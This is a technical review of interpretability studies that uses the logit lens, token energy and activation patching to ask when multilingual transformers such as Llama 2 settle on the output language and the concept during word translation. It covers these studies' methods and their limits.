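# When language and meaning appear across the layers of multilingual transformers

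## The question, the translation test and the terms needed

A multilingual language model handles many languages with a single set of weights. Researchers disagree on whether it also has a single internal representation for "cat", "chat" and "Katze" or a separate one for each language. Word translation is a small, well-controlled way to study this question. To translate English "cloud" into French, a model must determine both the output language (French) and the concept (cloud). In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) found that at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, the output language is determined a few layers before the concept. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, this happens around layer 12 for the language and layer 16 for the concept.

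They also conclude from further experiments that the model represents the concept in a form tied to no particular language. They acknowledge that the order alone cannot establish this. A model could select French as the output language and then run a routine specific to the English–French pair, without any concept shared across languages, and the language would still appear before the concept. The two claims therefore need to be judged separately, since evidence for the order is not necessarily evidence for language-agnostic concepts.

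### Inside the model

The models are decoder-only transformers, which read text from left to right and predict what comes next. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary (32,000 in Llama 2). A common word may be a single token, while a rarer one takes several. The French word "nuage" (cloud), for example, begins with the token "nu". The model looks up a fixed starting vector (4,096 numbers long in Llama 2 7B) for the token at each position in the prompt, then passes the vectors at all positions through a stack of layers.

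A layer does not replace these vectors. It adds something to each of them. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, write the step as

$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + f_j\left(h_1^{(j-1)}, \ldots, h_i^{(j-1)}\right)$$

where $h_i^{(j)}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $j$, and $f_j$ is whatever layer $j$ computes. The running vector at a position is the residual stream, and its value at one position after one layer is a latent.

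The brackets on the right contain only positions 1 to $i$, so information moves only from earlier positions to later ones. Within a layer, only attention moves information between positions, by giving each position a weighted mix of material from itself and the positions before it. The feed-forward network that follows works on each position separately, so information about "cloud" can reach the end of the prompt only through attention. Attention uses the latents from the previous layer, so if a researcher alters the latent at "cloud" after layer 10, the change can affect later positions no earlier than layer 11.

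After the last layer $m$, the model multiplies the latent at the final position $n$ by the unembedding matrix $U$, which has one row per vocabulary token. The product $z = U h_n^{(m)}$ contains a score for every token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, with the probability of token $t$ proportional to $e^{z_t}$.

The last position is the final token of the prompt, and the model predicts the next token from the latent there. The concept-word position is the last token of the word to be translated, the first position where the model has processed the whole word. Dumas and colleagues report that the concept arrives at the last position around layer 16. The model may well have computed the meaning of "cloud" many layers earlier, at the concept-word position, and only then moved it to the last position.

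### What "language" can mean here

One of the prompts that Wendler and colleagues used asks for the Chinese translation of the French word "fleur" (flower), so French is the input language and Chinese is the output language. When a researcher takes a latent from a middle layer and decodes it into a word as if it were the final latent, the result is often the English word "flower". The language of the decoded word can therefore be a third language, and it depends on the decoding method as well as on the model.

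Papers tend to use "language" for all of these, so it is easy to read too much into a result. The finding about order concerns only the output language. It does not imply that the latents have lost all traces of the input language by layer 12, and it does not show whether the model works in English along the way.

In this report, a "concept" is what translations of a word have in common. Concepts are written in capitals, so CLOUD is what "cloud" and "nuage" share. A language-agnostic representation is a representation of a concept that later layers can use in the same way whichever language it came from. Because this definition concerns only how later layers use the representation, a latent could meet it while still carrying plenty of information about the input language. Dumas and colleagues give a simple example of such independence, in which the latent is a sum, $z_C + z_\ell$, of a concept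 part and a language part lying in orthogonal subspaces. Changing one part then leaves the other unchanged. A model could also keep the two apart in a more complicated way.

### Readable, used, transferable

A property is readable from a latent if a researcher can recover it by analysing the latent. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property, such as the input language, from latents. Researchers also use sparse autoencoders, which decompose a latent into a few active directions from a large learned set, in the hope that each direction has a meaning a person can name. Other methods measure the similarity between latents or decode a middle-layer latent into a word.

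All of these methods leave the model's computation unchanged, so they can mislead about which information later layers use. A probe may detect a trace of the input language that no later layer uses. Decoding can miss information that later layers do use. Wendler and colleagues point out that any part of a latent at right angles to the output tokens' vectors has no effect on the decoded word, although later layers may depend on it.

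To show that the model uses a property, a researcher has to alter the model's representation of that property, usually by removing a component (ablation) or adding a vector (steering), and observe the output. The change in the output needs to be specific to the property, because damaging a latent can spoil an answer for unrelated reasons.

Transfer is a more demanding test. The researcher copies a latent from one run of the model into another, where the prompt has different languages and a different word, and checks whether the output changes as predicted. This method, called activation patching, comes closest to testing the definition of a language-agnostic representation because it uses the latent in a different language context. However, the latent contains everything the model has stored at that position, not just the concept. A successful transfer also shows only that later layers can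 use the copied latent, which is arguably weaker than showing that the model follows the same path in ordinary translation.

Most of the early evidence for shared representations was of the readable kind and came from encoder models, above all multilingual BERT (mBERT). This 12-layer transformer was trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides. In *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019) trained mBERT to tag parts of speech in Urdu, and it then tagged Hindi, which has a different script, with 91% accuracy. When trained on English, it tagged Japanese with only 49% accuracy. They also calculated the average difference between the vectors of English sentences and their German translations. When they added this difference to each English vector, the nearest German sentence was the correct translation more than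 half the time in all but the lowest layers. Libovický and colleagues (2019), in *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?*, likewise found that mBERT represents the input language approximately as a constant shift in its vectors. But the input language was still easy to read from the vectors. In *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations* (2020), a simple classifier identified it from averaged vectors with state-of-the-art accuracy.

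Similarity scores proved sensitive to how they were computed. One group had reported that sentences and their translations become less similar towards the higher layers of mBERT, and another that they become more similar. Del and Fishel (2021), in *Similarity of Sentence Representations in Multilingual LMs*, reproduced both results on the same data. They found the decline only when a special token at the start of the sentence represented the whole sentence and the correlation index PWCCA was used for the comparison. Even a robust similarity score would not show whether the model uses the similarity. Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019), in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, trained BERT models on one language each and found that a linear map aligns their vectors surprisingly well. These models share no parameters, so representations can be alignable without any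 shared computation.

Some of this work did intervene on the models. Muller, Elazar and colleagues (2021), in *First Align, then Predict*, ablated layers of mBERT and described the model as a multilingual encoder followed by a language-agnostic predictor. Their result concerns whole blocks of layers, not the representation of any one concept. *Cross-neutralising* (2020) subtracted one language's average vector from sentences in other languages, but measured the effect on its own probe, not on the model's predictions. Gonen, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *It's not Greek to mBERT*, came nearest to the later experiments. They split mBERT's vectors into a part that indicates the language and a part that carries the word, then changed only the language part. The correct translation ranked first in 10.5% of cases, against 3.6% for taking the word closest to the original. Dumas and colleagues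 describe their study as the first causal analysis of how models use such representations in multilingual processing. Given these precedents, their claim to be first is safest when limited to concepts in the middle layers of decoder-only models.

### Building the test

Gonen and colleagues also tried just asking. They gave mBERT a sentence of the form "The word 'SOURCE' in LANGUAGE is:" with a blank at the end, and it ranked the right translation first in 44.9% of cases. The decoder experiments do much the same, with worked examples in place of the instruction. Wendler and colleagues designed the prompt and Dumas and colleagues adapted it. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, later used it to follow EuroLLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model for mainly European languages, through its training. A prompt asking for CLOUD in French looks like this, with three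 of its five demonstrations left out:

```
English: "computer" - Français: "ordinateur"
...
English: "ant" - Français: "fourmi"
English: "cloud" - Français: "
```

The prompt ends with an opening quotation mark, and the correct next token is "nu", the first token of "nuage". This last position is useful to study because the quotation mark has no connection with clouds or French, and its starting vector is the same in every prompt built this way. Any difference between prompts at this position must therefore come from attention.

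The model can infer the task from the demonstrations, and the output language from the demonstrations and the label "Français". Dumas and colleagues removed this information in a control that paired random words in random languages under the labels A and B, so the model had no output language to infer. In the translation prompt, five examples establish that answers are in French before the model reads "cloud", which appears only once, just before the end. This layout may let the model identify the output language sooner, so some of the order that Dumas and colleagues found could be due to the prompt rather than to how models translate in general.

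Choosing the words is difficult because researchers score each answer by its first token. Wendler and colleagues wanted answers that were obvious and that belonged to only one language, but many tokens are shared between languages. The token "an" is common in English, French and German, so if a latent gives "an" a high probability, we can't tell which language it favours, and a chart that tracks only English would count all of that probability as English. Their cleanest set consists of 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations. For other languages, they translated these words and removed any that share an initial token with the English version, such as "photographier", which starts with "photo", as "photograph" does. This left 115 Russian words, 104 German words and only 56 French words. Because the filter removes words that look like their English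 translations, results from the remaining words may not hold for them.

Patching experiments need a stricter rule because they involve two concepts and two output languages. If a researcher copies a latent from a prompt that asks for BOOK in Italian into one that asks for LEMON in Chinese, the model might answer with either concept in either language, and the experiment depends on telling these four answers apart. Dumas and colleagues therefore required that the answers they tracked share no starting tokens with each other or with the English words for the two concepts. The rule has to cover concepts as well as languages because words for different concepts in the same language can start with the same token. If the vocabulary includes "li" as a token, for example, it could begin both "libro" (book) and "limone" (lemon) in Italian.

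Most words outside Chinese take more than one token, and the tokenizer can often split the same word in several ways. Wendler and colleagues therefore added up the probabilities of every token that could begin the word, so that "f", "fl" and "flow" all count towards "flower". The sum catches answers that a single token would miss, but it can also include probability that belongs to other words, since many words start with "f" and "fl" could begin either "flower" or "fleur". Körner and colleagues note a related problem, which is that a correct first token can still lead to the wrong word, because "organ" and "organizer" may begin with the same token. They let the model finish the word and compared it with the expected one.

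A concept can also have several correct names. Wendler and colleagues accepted one translation per word, so a correct synonym counted as a failure. Dumas and colleagues took their translations from BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary that groups words by meaning, and accepted all of them. For SHOP in French, "commerce", "magasin" and "boutique" are all correct. But accepting more words adds starting tokens, so more pairs of concepts share one and have to be excluded.

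Körner and colleagues accepted only one answer per word, then read EuroLLM's French-to-English output by hand, which shows some of what automatic scoring gets wrong. The dataset expected "wife" for "femme", but the model wrote "woman", an equally good translation. "Avocat" can mean either attorney or avocado. The model left "balustrade" unchanged where the dataset expected "rail", but "balustrade" is also an English word. Words that exist in both languages with different meanings are a harder problem. The model copied French "coin" (corner) unchanged, and because "coin" is also an English word, a score that checked only the language of the answer would accept it.

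The range of concepts is narrow too. Dumas and colleagues drew theirs from a list of 200 picturable words in Basic English. Their main patching experiment covers 200 pairs of prompts, but the pairs reuse 41 concepts on one side and 38 on the other. Because the concepts repeat, their error bars, computed over pairs, probably understate the uncertainty about new words. Körner and colleagues used 398 concepts in 256 pairs, but these were also all nouns.

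The test also assumes that the model can translate. Llama 2's training text was almost 90% English and only 0.13% Chinese, but that is still 2.6 billion Chinese tokens, and the model handles the Chinese prompts well. Wendler and colleagues saw a much lower success rate in Estonian, where only one of 99 test words was a single token. EuroLLM largely failed on Welsh and Swahili, which its training data did not include. If a concept does not appear in a language like these, the model may not know the word.

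## Reading each layer as words with the logit lens

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, decodes the latent at a given layer as if no layers remained. It is the simplest way to find out what a model has computed by that layer, and it needs no training. The model normally applies its unembedding matrix $U$ only after the last layer, but $U$ can multiply the latent at any layer because all latents have the same length.

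Wendler and colleagues illustrate the method with the prompt that asks for the Chinese translation of "fleur". The correct next token is 花. The researcher proceeds as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save the latent at the last position $n$ after every layer $j$.
2. Rescale each latent in the way the model rescales its final latent before producing an output. Call the result $h_n^{(j)}$.
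3. Multiply it by $U$ and apply the softmax function.
4. Compare the probability of 花 with that of "flower", layer by layer.

The probability of token $t$ after layer $j$ is therefore

$$P(x_{n+1} = t \mid h_n^{(j)}) = \frac{e^{u_t \cdot h_n^{(j)}}}{\sum_{s} e^{u_s \cdot h_n^{(j)}}}$$

where $u_t$ is the row of $U$ that belongs to token $t$ and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. After the last layer, this is the model's real prediction. After an earlier layer, it is the prediction the model would make if that latent went straight to the output. A token scores highly when its row of $U$ points in roughly the same direction as the latent. In Llama 2 7B, the final layer correctly ranks 花 first, but middle layers rank "flower" first, although the prompt contains no English at all.

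Wendler and colleagues take the probability of 花 as the probability of Chinese, and the probability of "flower" as the probability of English. Each "language probability" is the probability of a single word, so it can rise only when the latent favours both the right concept and the right language.

### Three phases in Llama 2

The study covered Llama 2 in three sizes, 7B, 13B and 70B, which have 32, 40 and 80 layers. Besides translation, it used a repetition task, in which the model copies a word in the same language, and a cloze task, in which the model supplies the word missing from a sentence, such as "ball" in a sentence about soccer and basketball. For answers in Chinese, it used 353 translation prompts, with German, French and Russian as input languages, and 139 prompts for each of the other two tasks.

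In the translation and cloze tasks, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the probability of the English word rose steeply. It then declined while the probability of the Chinese word slowly grew, overtook it and jumped in the last five layers. The probability of the input word, "fleur" in the example, stayed at zero throughout. English also came first when the output language was German, French or Russian, and in Mistral 7B, which is outside the Llama family. The main exception was the Chinese repetition task, where the probability of the Chinese word rose alongside that of the English one.

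Wendler and colleagues then took two further measurements of translation into Chinese in the 70B model. The first is the entropy of the decoded distribution, which measures how widely the probability is spread across tokens. The entropy would be about 15 bits if all 32,000 tokens were equally likely, and 1 bit if two tokens shared all the probability equally.

The second, token energy, measures how much of a latent affects the decoded word at all. It compares the latent's alignment with the vocabulary to the alignment of an average token:

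$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{v}\sum_{t} \cos^2(u_t, h)}{\frac{1}{v^2}\sum_{s,t} \cos^2(u_s, u_t)}$$

Here $v$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The numerator is the average squared cosine between the latent and the token vectors, and the denominator is the same average among the token vectors themselves. A latent with $E = 1$ is as well aligned with the vocabulary as a randomly chosen token. At $E = 0.2$ its typical cosine with a token is a fifth as large, and most of the latent points in directions that have little effect on the decoded word.

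| Layers (70B) | Entropy | Token energy | Favoured version of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | neither |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises to about 30% | Chinese |

The token vectors span all 8,192 dimensions of the space, so every part of a latent affects the lens's output at least slightly. But the vectors are spread unevenly, with a quarter of the principal components accounting for half of their variance, so a latent can point mostly in directions where the token vectors vary little.

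Wendler and colleagues interpret the phases as a passage through three spaces. In the first, the model combines tokens into words and larger units. In the second, it represents the concept, along with information about the context and the output language. In the third, it maps the concept to a word in the output language and discards whatever is irrelevant to the next token, which would explain the late rise in token energy. The first step is the hardest to check with their data, because they decoded only the last position and the model must assemble the word "fleur" at the concept-word position.

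### English words, or concepts that lie near them

The middle phase has two competing explanations. The model may translate "fleur" into "flower" and then "flower" into 花, using English as a pivot. Alternatively, the latent may represent the concept FLOWER in a form that belongs to no language, and "flower" may score highest only because its row of $U$ is closer to that representation than the row for 花 is. Training mostly on English text could well produce such a bias. Under this second explanation, the model never translates into English, and "flower" appears only because the researcher decoded the latent before the final layer.

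Wendler and colleagues favour the concept explanation, mainly because of token energy. If the latent at layer 60 were essentially the vector for "flower", it should lie close to the output tokens, but it does not. They still describe English as a pivot in a semantic sense, because the concepts themselves are biased towards English.

I would not put much weight on token energy, though, because the latent also has to carry other information, such as the output language. This would lower its token energy whether or not the concept part was English. Even a small English component could be the only part that later layers use to produce 花. A more direct test would be to remove the component along "flower" from the latent and see whether the model still writes 花.

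### Models with a different dominant language

If English appears because it dominates the training text, another dominant language should be able to replace it. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, tested this with three 13B models of 40 layers each. Llama 2 was trained on hardly any Japanese. Swallow is Llama 2 trained further on 100 billion tokens, 90% of them Japanese. LLM-jp was trained from scratch on 300 billion tokens, half English and half Japanese.

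The test set had 166 concepts in English, French, Japanese and Chinese. Because many answers take several tokens, Zhong and colleagues scored whole words. They decoded the probability of the first token at a given layer, fed that token to the model, decoded the probability of the second token at the same layer, and so on, then multiplied the probabilities. This is stricter than scoring an answer by its first token alone.

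When the output language was Japanese, the middle layers of Llama 2 showed English, those of Swallow showed a mixture of English and Japanese, and those of LLM-jp showed mostly Japanese. In Japanese repetition and cloze tasks, LLM-jp's English probabilities were close to zero. The results were more surprising for French and Chinese, which are not among the main training languages of Swallow or LLM-jp. LLM-jp's middle layers favoured Japanese words when it had to answer in Chinese and English words when it had to answer in French. In translation between French and Chinese, the favoured language depended on the output language rather than the input language. The latents in these layers therefore seem to carry information about the output language before the output word becomes the most probable.

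Two details weaken this result. Swallow did not follow the pattern when translating between French and Chinese, since it gave Japanese words higher probabilities when the output language was French than when it was Chinese. Zhong and colleagues suspect that French–Chinese word pairs in its training text caused this but could not verify it. The Chinese and Japanese words also overlap more than the design suggests. For example, "principle" is 原则 in Chinese and 原則 in Japanese, which differ only in the second character, so part of the Japanese score may come from the first character of the Chinese answer.

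*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to ordinary text. The hypothesis, named after a theory of how the human brain stores meaning, is that inputs with the same meaning produce similar latents in the middle layers, whatever their language. These latents should also lie close to words in the model's dominant language. In an English-dominated model, for example, the latent after the Chinese for "This paper is so hard to" should lie closer to "write" than to the Chinese word for "write".

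For the second part, they gave Llama 3 the openings of 1,000 Chinese Wikipedia passages and compared the probability of the actual next token with that of its English translation. Up to about layer 17, neither was more probable than chance. From there until layer 31, the English token was much more probable. When Baichuan-2, a model trained mainly on Chinese, was given English text, Chinese tokens were more probable in its middle layers, and English tokens became more probable only in its final layers.

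These reversals show that the training mix matters and that English is not special. They do not distinguish between the two explanations, because a model that used its dominant language as a pivot would produce the same charts as one whose concepts are merely biased towards that language. BLOOM, which had a more balanced training mix, is more informative. Wu and colleagues found no dominant language in its middle layers, where the closest tokens were mostly symbols with no clear meaning. Yet across 5,260 English sentences and their Chinese translations, matching sentences had more similar middle-layer latents than unrelated ones, in BLOOM as in the other models. A model can apparently represent translations similarly without passing through words that the lens can decode.

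They found similar effects outside human languages. At the commas in Python lists, the middle layers of Llama 2 favoured "and" over the token that came next. This fits the concept explanation better than the pivot one. It is more natural to suppose that a state meaning "another item follows" lies close to "and", since it is hard to see why a model would need to translate Python into English to continue a list.

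Zhong and colleagues asked in Japanese in which month the Japanese school year begins. The middle layers of Llama 2 favoured September, the usual answer for American schools, and the correct answer, April, appeared only in later layers. If the middle layers had represented April as a language-neutral concept that merely lay near an English word, the lens should have shown "April" in English. The bias therefore seems to affect the fact itself, not only the word used to express it. LLM-jp did not make this mistake.

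*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) adds evidence that the training mix matters. It repeated the word translation test on Llama 2 7B and the newer Aya-23-8B and Apertus-8B, listed here in increasing order of multilingual ability. English was never the input or output language, but its words were still tracked. They competed strongly with the output language in Llama 2, less in Aya-23 and least in Apertus, where the output language also rose at an earlier layer. In all three models, the decoded words became clearly visible only in the later layers.

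### Free text and steering

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue against a universal concept space. They had four models write freely rather than choose a single correct word. The developers list one main training language for Gemma-2-27B, five for Mixtral-8x22B, eight for Llama-3.1-70B and 23 for Aya-23-35B. Each model wrote 720 sentences. For each word, GPT-4o judged whether an exact translation or close synonym appeared among the English words decoded from the model's latents, and the researchers checked 100 of these judgements by hand.

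In Mandarin, the share of words with an English match was 71% for Gemma, 69% for Mixtral, 55% for Llama and 41% for Aya-23. Multilingual training seems to reduce the effect without eliminating it. The test is lenient, since a single match anywhere among the decoded words is enough. The number of training languages does not explain why Mixtral shows more English than Llama in French and German, which are well represented in the training of both.

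The effect was strongest for nouns and verbs. When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, "eau" (water), "lac" (lake) and "soleil" (sun) appeared in English first, while "du" and "le" did not. If the model had composed the sentence in English and translated it at the end, articles and prepositions should also have appeared in English first, so whole-sentence translation is unlikely. Both explanations remain possible for content words.

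Besides decoding the latents, Schut and colleagues added vectors to them while the models were writing. They built a topic vector by averaging latents over sentences about a topic, such as animals, and subtracting the average over contrasting sentences. A second vector pushed the model towards the desired output language. They counted an attempt as successful if the model used the target word without becoming repetitive or incoherent. Topic vectors from English sentences generally worked better than vectors from sentences in the output language itself. They argue that the language of the sentences should make no difference if the concept space is universal.

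I think this result counts against a perfectly neutral space but not against a shared one. An English vector can make a model write about animals in Dutch only if the model can use information from the English sentences when it writes Dutch. Topic vectors from different languages were also similar, with cosines of about 0.8. English vectors might work better because they are cleaner, since the models have seen far more English text. Their advantage may also depend on the setup, because Schut and colleagues reported results for the best layers, and English vectors were the least sensitive to the choice of layer.

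Wu and colleagues found a smaller difference in a similar experiment. They shifted the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese text in Llama 3 using the difference between the latents for "Good" and "Bad", or for their equivalents in the language of the text. The English words worked about as well as the Spanish or Chinese ones, and the results in Llama 2 were very similar. Sentiment is a cruder target than a specific word, so the two experiments may not conflict.

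Schut and colleagues also mixed latents from two languages. They took a prompt for the capital of Canada in English and in Dutch and combined the latents as

$$\alpha\, h_{\text{Dutch}} + (1-\alpha)\, h_{\text{English}}$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If each latent is a sum of a concept part and a language part, mixing should change only the language. Over many countries, accuracy generally stayed between the accuracies for the two separate languages, and the models tended to answer in English. This is what a sum of two parts predicts. But two unrelated representations that both favour "Ottawa" could also favour it when mixed, so the experiment is weak evidence that the representation is shared.

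Schut and colleagues suggest that the disagreement may come partly from differences between the tasks. A translation prompt has one correct answer, while free text has many possible continuations. A model may also contain a shared representation of a concept without using it in every task.

### Where the lens misleads

The model never learned to make its middle-layer latents readable through $U$, so a nearly uniform distribution in the first 40 layers of Llama 2 70B does not show that the concept is absent there. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between scripts, analyzes only the last ten layers for this reason. In those layers, the logit lens showed words spelled in Latin letters, which would be missed by counting only answers in their usual script.

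Researchers can try to correct for the mismatch with a tuned lens, which learns an adjustment for each layer that brings the layer's latents close to the final latent, and then applies $U$. Wendler and colleagues deliberately avoided it because it is trained to match the final output. It could therefore learn to turn a latent near "flower" into 花, erasing the effect they wanted to study.

Bayazit and colleagues show how much depends on this choice by comparing the raw lens and the tuned lens with a third method that does not decode words. It fits a statistical model to latents from text in each language, then estimates which language's cluster a new latent most resembles. On exam-style questions in many languages, the raw lens assigned by far the most probability to English. The tuned lens and the cluster method favoured the language of the question, and the gap was especially large for models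 of intermediate multilingual ability such as Llama 3.1. The comparison cannot separate input language from output language, because the question and the expected continuation were in the same language. It also does not show which method is right, since a latent can lie among other latents from Turkish text and still decode to an English word.

Another problem with training a lens is that the result depends on the training text. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) compares lenses fitted on English text with lenses fitted on Chinese text. For the same latents in Ministral-3-8B, the two gave different top tokens on 64–100% of prompts, depending on the layer. Lenses fitted on different samples of the same language disagreed on only 1–10%. In Qwen3.5-9B, the English and Chinese lenses disagreed on 51–80%. So the language a trained lens shows may partly depend on the language of the text used to fit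 it.

The raw lens avoids that problem but favours words that have their own token. "Flower" is one token in Llama 2, so a latent can point directly to it. If the tokenizer splits a word, the lens can only show its first piece. All the Chinese words in the study by Wendler and colleagues were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words. In the repetition task, the detour through English was least pronounced for Chinese, which Wendler and colleagues suggest is due to tokenization. Estonian doesn't fit this explanation well, because almost all of its words take several tokens, yet in repetition they overtook the English ones in the intermediate layers, much as in Chinese.

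More recent tokenizers still favour English. For the words that Schut and colleagues used, Llama 3.1 uses an average of 1.39 tokens per word in English, 1.80 in Mandarin and a little over two in French, German and Dutch. Mixtral averages 3.52 tokens per word in Mandarin, and none of the Mandarin words in the set is a single token. Its high rate of English matches in Mandarin may therefore be partly due to the lack of single-token Mandarin words for the lens to show.

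Identical spellings also inflate the count, since a word such as "water" is both English and Dutch. Schut and colleagues list 75 Dutch words, 14 of which are spelled exactly as in English, and they show the share of such words separately in their charts. Mandarin doesn't have this problem, so in this respect its figures are the most trustworthy figures for the four languages.

Chinese and Japanese tokens are also hard to tell apart because the two languages share many characters. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applied the lens to models that reason in Japanese but could not separate the two, so it compared only English with non-English tokens. *LinguaMap* (2026) reduces the ambiguity by decoding a whole sequence at each layer and identifying the language of complete words rather than fragments.

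A chart that tracks only English and the output language misses words from any third language, such as the Japanese words in LLM-jp. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) therefore tracks synonyms in 13 languages. Tracking more languages produces more accidental matches, so the paper applies a threshold of 0.1 to the probabilities.

### Meaning first, output language last?

Despite these problems, the raw lens shows a consistent order when Llama 2 translates words. The concept becomes readable as an English word around the middle of the model, and the word in the output language replaces it only near the end. This order suggests, but does not prove, that the model determines the concept before the output language.

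However, the scoring makes this order hard to avoid. A latent that specified Chinese but no concept would not raise the probability of 花, so the Chinese curve would stay flat even if the output language were already set. Such a latent might raise the probability of Chinese tokens in general. Wendler and colleagues looked for this kind of pattern by mapping the latents of the 70B model together with all the Chinese answers and their English equivalents, but the latents passed through the English cluster before reaching the Chinese one. If the latents encode early on that the answer should be in Chinese, they must do so mostly in directions that the lens barely detects, and a token energy of about 20% leaves plenty of room for that.

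Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, found a related order in newer models, including Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3.5 9B. They report that, under both the lens and activation patching, the models default to English in the middle layers and settle on a specific output language only later. The lens thus suggests that a model has the meaning of "fleur" well before it settles on Chinese as the output language, whereas the patching experiments of Dumas and colleagues on Llama 2 7B indicate that the output language comes first.

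## Swapping activations to find when output language and concept arrive

The logit lens shows only which words a latent resembles, whereas activation patching lets the remaining layers process the latent. Dumas, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) preferred patching partly for this reason in *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?*, the workshop version of *Separating Tongue from Thought*.

### One latent, two prompts

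A patch copies a latent from a donor prompt into a recipient prompt (Dumas and colleagues call them "source" and "target"). In their main experiment, the donor prompt contains five German-to-Italian translation examples, followed by a German word to translate into Italian, such as "Buch" (book). The recipient prompt has the same format, but its five examples are French-to-Chinese and the word to translate is French, such as "citron" (lemon).

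To patch at layer $j$, the researcher runs the donor prompt $S$ and saves the latent at its last position, $n_S$, after that layer. The recipient prompt $T$ then runs up to the same layer, where the saved latent replaces the one at its last position, $n_T$:

$$h_{n_T}^{(j)}(T) = h_{n_S}^{(j)}(S)$$

The remaining layers finish the computation, and the researcher records the probabilities of the possible answers. The researcher alters only one latent per run, then repeats the procedure for the next layer. Dumas and colleagues number the layers of Llama 2 7B from 0 to 31.

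Whatever the last position collected up to layer $j$ now comes from the donor prompt. After layer $j$ it can collect only from the recipient prompt, whose earlier positions are unchanged because information never moves backwards. If the model answers in Italian, Italian must have come with the copied latent, since there is no Italian in the recipient prompt. If it answers with LEMON, the later layers must have fetched the concept from "citron". This gives four possible answers:

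| Answer | Output language from | Concept from | What the copied latent supplies | Layers where it dominated in Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEMON in Chinese (柠檬) | recipient | recipient | neither | 0–11 |
| LEMON in Italian ("limone") | donor | recipient | output language only | about 12–16 |
| BOOK in Italian ("libro") | donor | donor | both | from about 16 to 31 |
| BOOK in Chinese (书) | recipient | donor | concept only | none |

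If the concept arrived first, the copied latent at some layers would carry BOOK but nothing about Italian. The later layers would then take the output language from the recipient's examples and output 书, Chinese for "book". The experiment could therefore have contradicted the claimed order, but it did not.

The table doesn't account for the possibility that a copied latent already contains a property that later layers overwrite with the recipient's version. A swap shows the layer after which the model no longer takes a property from the prompt, but the property may have entered the latent earlier.

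The scoring also covers only these four answers. If a patch switched the model's output to Italian but garbled the concept, the model might write some other Italian word, and none of the four probabilities would rise. Qian and Scherrer, who also patch the last position one layer at a time, avoid this problem by letting the model continue writing and identifying the language of its text with an automatic classifier, fastText.

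### From "柠檬" to "limone" to "libro"

Averaged over the 200 pairs of prompts, the model's favoured answer changed twice as the patch moved to later layers. With patches at layers 0 to 11, the model still gave the recipient's answer, LEMON in Chinese. From layer 12 it gave LEMON in Italian, and from about layer 16 it gave BOOK in Italian. The second change is not sharp. Dumas and colleagues include layer 16 in both the second and third ranges in their text, but start the third at layer 17 in a caption, and elsewhere say that the concept seems to enter over layers 16 to 20.

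A patch at layer 14 shows how the middle answer comes about:

1. By layer 14 of the donor run, the last position has picked up from the prompt that the answer should be in Italian. It has not yet taken the concept from "Buch".
2. The patch puts this latent at the end of the recipient prompt. Whatever the recipient's own latent contained about answering in Chinese is gone.
3. From layer 15 on, attention at the last position reads the recipient prompt. It finds "citron" where the donor prompt had "Buch", and brings in LEMON.
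4. The later layers do not restore Chinese, although the recipient's examples are still there to read. The last layers therefore express LEMON in Italian, and the model begins to write "limone".

Neither prompt contains a French-to-Italian example, yet the model translates from French into Italian. The output language can evidently change while the concept stays the same. Dumas and colleagues accept that this does not rule out a separate routine for each pair of languages, since the later layers could be running a French-to-Italian routine.

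Because the curves are averaged over pairs, a smooth change between layers 16 and 20 could mean that the concept builds up gradually in every pair, or that it arrives suddenly but at different layers for different words. Plotting each pair separately would distinguish these cases. It would also show whether the gap between the layers where output language and concept arrive depends on the word, for instance on whether the input word has several tokens.

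### Testing the two boundaries

At layer 14, the copied latent could already contain BOOK and still lead to "limone", because the later layers retrieve LEMON and might override BOOK. To check when the concept arrives, Dumas and colleagues therefore used a patchscope, a method that decodes a latent with the model itself. They copied donor latents into a prompt that only repeats things ("king king", "1135 1135", "hello hello") and ends with a placeholder. A model that follows the pattern should name whatever the latent at the placeholder represents.

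The repetition prompt doesn't contain lemon, which could compete with BOOK. Across 38 donor prompts, the concept still became decodable only from layer 16, where it appeared as the Italian word. This agrees with the swap result, which makes it less likely that the swap missed a concept already present in earlier layers. But a repetition prompt may work only for latents that resemble words, so it could fail on a concept in a more abstract form.

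The other checks concern the early layers, where the swap had no effect. Either the latent at the last position carries nothing about the task there, or donor and recipient carry the same thing. Dumas and colleagues replaced the donor prompt with increasingly uninformative ones and watched whether the model still answered the French-to-Chinese prompt correctly:

| Donor prompt | Effect on the probability of the correct Chinese answer |
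|---|---|
| Random words in random languages, same layout | no drop at layers 0–11 |
| Only a label and an opening quotation mark | drops from layer 4 |
| Random words, with "@" for each quotation mark | drops in the earliest layers, little effect at layers 5–11 |
| The "@" prompt with its characters shuffled | very low, though not zero |

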